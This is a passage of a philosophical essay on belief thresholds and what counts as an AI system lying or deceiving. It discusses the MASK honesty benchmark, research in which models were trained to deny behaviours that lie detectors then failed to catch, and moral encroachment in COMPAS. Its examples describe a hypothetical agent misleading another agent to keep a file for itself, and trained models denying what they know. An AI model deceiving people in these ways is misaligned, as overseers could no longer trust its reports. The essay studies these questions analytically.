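So the definition behaves like a stake-sensitive threshold, although it doesn't contain one, because the agent's belief changes at the credence where deleting stops being worthwhile. Worse, on the live server the agent acquires the opposite belief, which it considers only 7% likely. Similarly, when her house is at risk, Hannah joins the queue, just as she would if she had observed that the bank would be closed. By this definition she believes that it will be closed, despite being 95% confident that it will be open.

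The result is less strange if the agent has more options. Suppose it can also move the file to an archive, and does so when it is unsure. It would not do that after either observation, so it believes neither claim. Similarly, Hannah tells her wife that the bank will probably be open, which she would not do if she had seen a notice saying it was closed, so she does not count as believing that it is closed. The definition therefore gives more sensible results when the tester looks at everything a system does, and is least reliable for a program that can only approve or refuse.

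Starace and colleagues describe Ward's definition of belief as acceptance rather than a mental state. So if a tester watches only what a lawyer does at trial, it counts the lawyer as believing that her client is innocent, even if she merely accepts it. This matters for predicting what she will do after the trial, or what the agent from the test server will do on the live server, though it may not matter for predicting only her next move in court.

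### How the threshold changes verdicts of lying

According to Krauss in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, almost all philosophers agree that lying requires saying something you believe is false. Suppose the first agent wants to keep the file for its own use and tells the second "a program still uses it", although its credence in that claim is 0.07. If the threshold for belief is 0.8 or 0.9, the first agent believes the claim is false, so it is lying. If the threshold is 0.98, it has no outright belief either way, so it isn't lying.

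A stake-sensitive threshold has the awkward result that the same words, asserted with the same credence, are a lie on the test server but not on the live one, where they could do more harm. With a threshold of 0.98, a system could, without lying, assert anything in which its credence was above 0.02.

Definitions of deception can have the opposite problem. Starace and colleagues give Ward's conditions, under which an agent deceives someone about a claim if it intentionally causes that person's decision, the person believes the claim although it is false, and the agent does not believe it. The agent only has to lack the belief, so a higher threshold makes deception easier to establish. Suppose the first agent says "no program uses it" to get the file deleted, with a credence of 0.93, and is wrong. This was an honest mistake if the threshold is 0.8, but deception if the threshold is 0.98, because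 the agent then didn't believe what it said.

One solution is to define lying by credence. Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, requires only that the speaker consider the statement more likely to be false than true. By that standard, "a program still uses it" is a lie on both servers. This works like a fixed cut-off of 0.5, whatever the threshold for belief.

*Gradual Lies* (2026) defines the degree of a lie as the degree of the assertion minus the degree of the belief. "I think" weakens an assertion and "definitely" strengthens it. If a flat statement has a degree of 0.9 and one with "I think" has 0.6, the agent's statement about the file is a lie of degree 0.83, or 0.53 with "I think". However, "definitely no program uses it", at a degree of 1, would be a lie of degree 0.07, which most people would call a slight exaggeration. Calculating these degrees doesn't require a threshold, but a developer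 who has to decide whether a model lies too often would still need a cut-off for the degree of lying.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer to a question about a variable as the value the system considers most probable, without using a threshold or stakes. This definition suits a model that has to give a single answer, but it makes the answer depend on how the question divides the possibilities. Suppose an agent's credences are 0.40 that no program uses a file, 0.35 that the payroll program does, and 0.25 that the backup program does. The honest answer to "Which program uses the file?" is "none", but the honest answer to "Does any program use the file?" is "yes", because the credences for the two programs add up to 0.60.

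Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that someone who asks about a variable may want something other than a best guess. She may want to know whether the system believes any value is the right one, how confident it is in each, or what value it expects on average. Only the question about outright belief needs a threshold. For the agent that is 93% confident, the best guess is "none" on both servers and the credence in that answer is 0.93, whatever the threshold.

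Training may not produce honesty in this sense. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. A system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluator would judge to be true, which can differ from honest answers when the questions are too hard for the evaluator.

### What honesty tests count as belief

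Researchers who test models for lying need a working definition of belief, even though philosophers haven't agreed on one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie. They first give the model a prompt that makes a false statement tempting, such as a request to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. They then ask about the same fact in three neutral prompts. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. Another model converts each response into a definite answer or marks it as unclear. If the model's answers to the neutral questions are inconsistent, it counts as having "no belief" and cannot have lied. If they are consistent and its statement under pressure contradicts them, it counts as having lied.

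This procedure implies a rough threshold. If a model's answers are independent and it gives a particular answer with probability q each time, it gives that answer to all three questions with probability q³ and to all five with probability q⁵. At q = 0.93, these probabilities are about 80% and 70%. The chance of passing reaches 50% when q is about 0.79 for three questions and 0.87 for five. Real answers to related questions aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide. A lower temperature would make a model more likely to pass.

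How strictly the test defines belief affects the results. Of the models Ren and colleagues tested, the smallest version of Llama 3.2 lied least often, in 13.1% of the examples, but was explicitly honest in only 13.9%. In the rest, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was honest in 47.6%. Larger models tended to lie more often, but the trend weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the examples in which a model had no consistent belief.

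The neutral prompts don't mention any stakes, so the test measures belief in one setting and compares it with a statement made in another. That is reasonable if the threshold for belief is fixed. The designers took care to avoid pressure prompts that could count as new evidence, but the prompts may change how serious a mistake would be. If the threshold rises with the stakes, a model could have a belief in the neutral setting, lose it under pressure, and then say the opposite. The test would count this as a lie, although the model had no contrary belief at the time. In a follow-up, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statements had been honest, and its replies matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This suggests that most of the verdicts would stand even if the threshold rises with the stakes, to the extent that GPT-4o's reports about itself can be trusted.

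In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) say that a model lies only if it knows that it is lying in the context where it makes the statement. They note that some earlier researchers counted a contrary belief held in any context. They trained 13 models to behave in ways that the models then denied. One of these models assumes that the user is a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with feminine endings, but says it has no information about the user's gender. In its reasoning just before the denial, it writes that it does know. This reasoning is much better evidence of a contrary belief than an answer from another conversation.

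Methods that detected lies fairly well when a prompt had told the model to lie did much worse on the trained models. For three methods that rely on internal activity or token probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A method that reads the model's written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose beliefs were visible there. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

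As an example of a claim a safety case might need, they give "model M does not believe it has goal G", with a probability of at least 95%. The 95% is the auditor's confidence, but the word "believe" involves a second threshold, which is how high the model's credence must be to count as belief. If that threshold is stake-sensitive, it could be very high here, because a mistake about a dangerous goal would be serious. A model with a credence of 0.93 that it had the goal would then not believe that it did, and the reassuring claim would be true. An auditor would do better to ask for an upper limit on the model's credence.

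### Whether moral stakes belong in the record

Ma and Valton ask what AI systems ought to believe, and they think both practical and moral stakes matter. They illustrate the practical side with a diagnostic program that needs stronger evidence for cancer than for flu. They also make the standard of evidence depend on how people will use a system. A program that makes life-or-death treatment decisions by itself needs more evidence than one that advises a doctor, and an online symptom checker needs less than either.

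Moral encroachment is the claim that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified or whether someone ought to hold it. Ma and Valton apply it to COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. It gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. They suggest that COMPAS should have considered the effect on sentencing and the risk of discrimination before producing such scores, and that this might have made the scores less biased and also more accurate.

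The example gives moral encroachment less support than it seems to. A purist can also condemn the two scores, because the offences provided much better evidence about Prater than about Borden. A test of the moral claim would need a score that the evidence supports but that the program still ought not to produce. Ma and Valton themselves disagree about whether a belief like the one about Borden wrongs her if nobody ever acts on it or mentions it.

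The main objection to their proposal is that it lets people's interests affect the record of the evidence. This objection applies most clearly to one possibility they raise without endorsing it in any particular case. A program that assesses the risk of child abuse might have a duty to raise its credence in the child's testimony and lower its credence in the alleged abuser's. Suppose the evidence supports the child's account to degree 0.4. If missing a real case is four times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, a social worker should visit at any credence above 0.2, so she should already visit at 0.4. Raising the figure to 0.6 for moral reasons would not change her decision. But a court that later read 0.6 and decided on the balance of probabilities would find against the accused, which the evidence alone does not support.

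Ma and Valton prefer the version of encroachment in which the stakes change the threshold. If the program stores a credence of 0.4 and only the threshold depends on the stakes, the social worker and the court can both use that number. This answers the objection for readers who can see the credence, but those who receive only a verdict such as "high risk" still can't tell how much of it comes from the evidence and how much from a decision about which errors to avoid.

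Another reply is that interests have always shaped the record. COMPAS uses data on whether members of a defendant's family have been in prison, which may partly reflect how the police have treated the neighbourhood. And if people have habitually believed children less than they should, a program trained on their decisions will do the same. Raising its credence in children's testimony would then make it more accurate. A purist can welcome that correction, because it is made on the ground that the program underestimates how reliable the testimony is. She objects only to raising the credence further on the ground that the child deserves to be believed. An auditor can check the first adjustment against the outcomes of past cases, but could not use outcomes to check whether the second was the right size.

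Ma and Valton ask whether a program ought to "form or output" a belief, but purists would treat forming a belief and outputting it differently. A purist can agree that COMPAS should not have given a judge the figure 8 without conceding that the stakes affect what the evidence supports. Similarly, a doctor may hold back an early suspicion of cancer until the biopsy. Ma and Valton leave a full reply to purists for another occasion, but their cancer example suggests that a single stored number leaves out how stable a credence is. A 75% chance based on a scan and a biopsy is much less likely to change with the next test than a 75% chance based on a review of symptoms. An agent that reads "0.93" in a log would likewise have to be told whether the figure came from one quick search or from a check of every program on the server.
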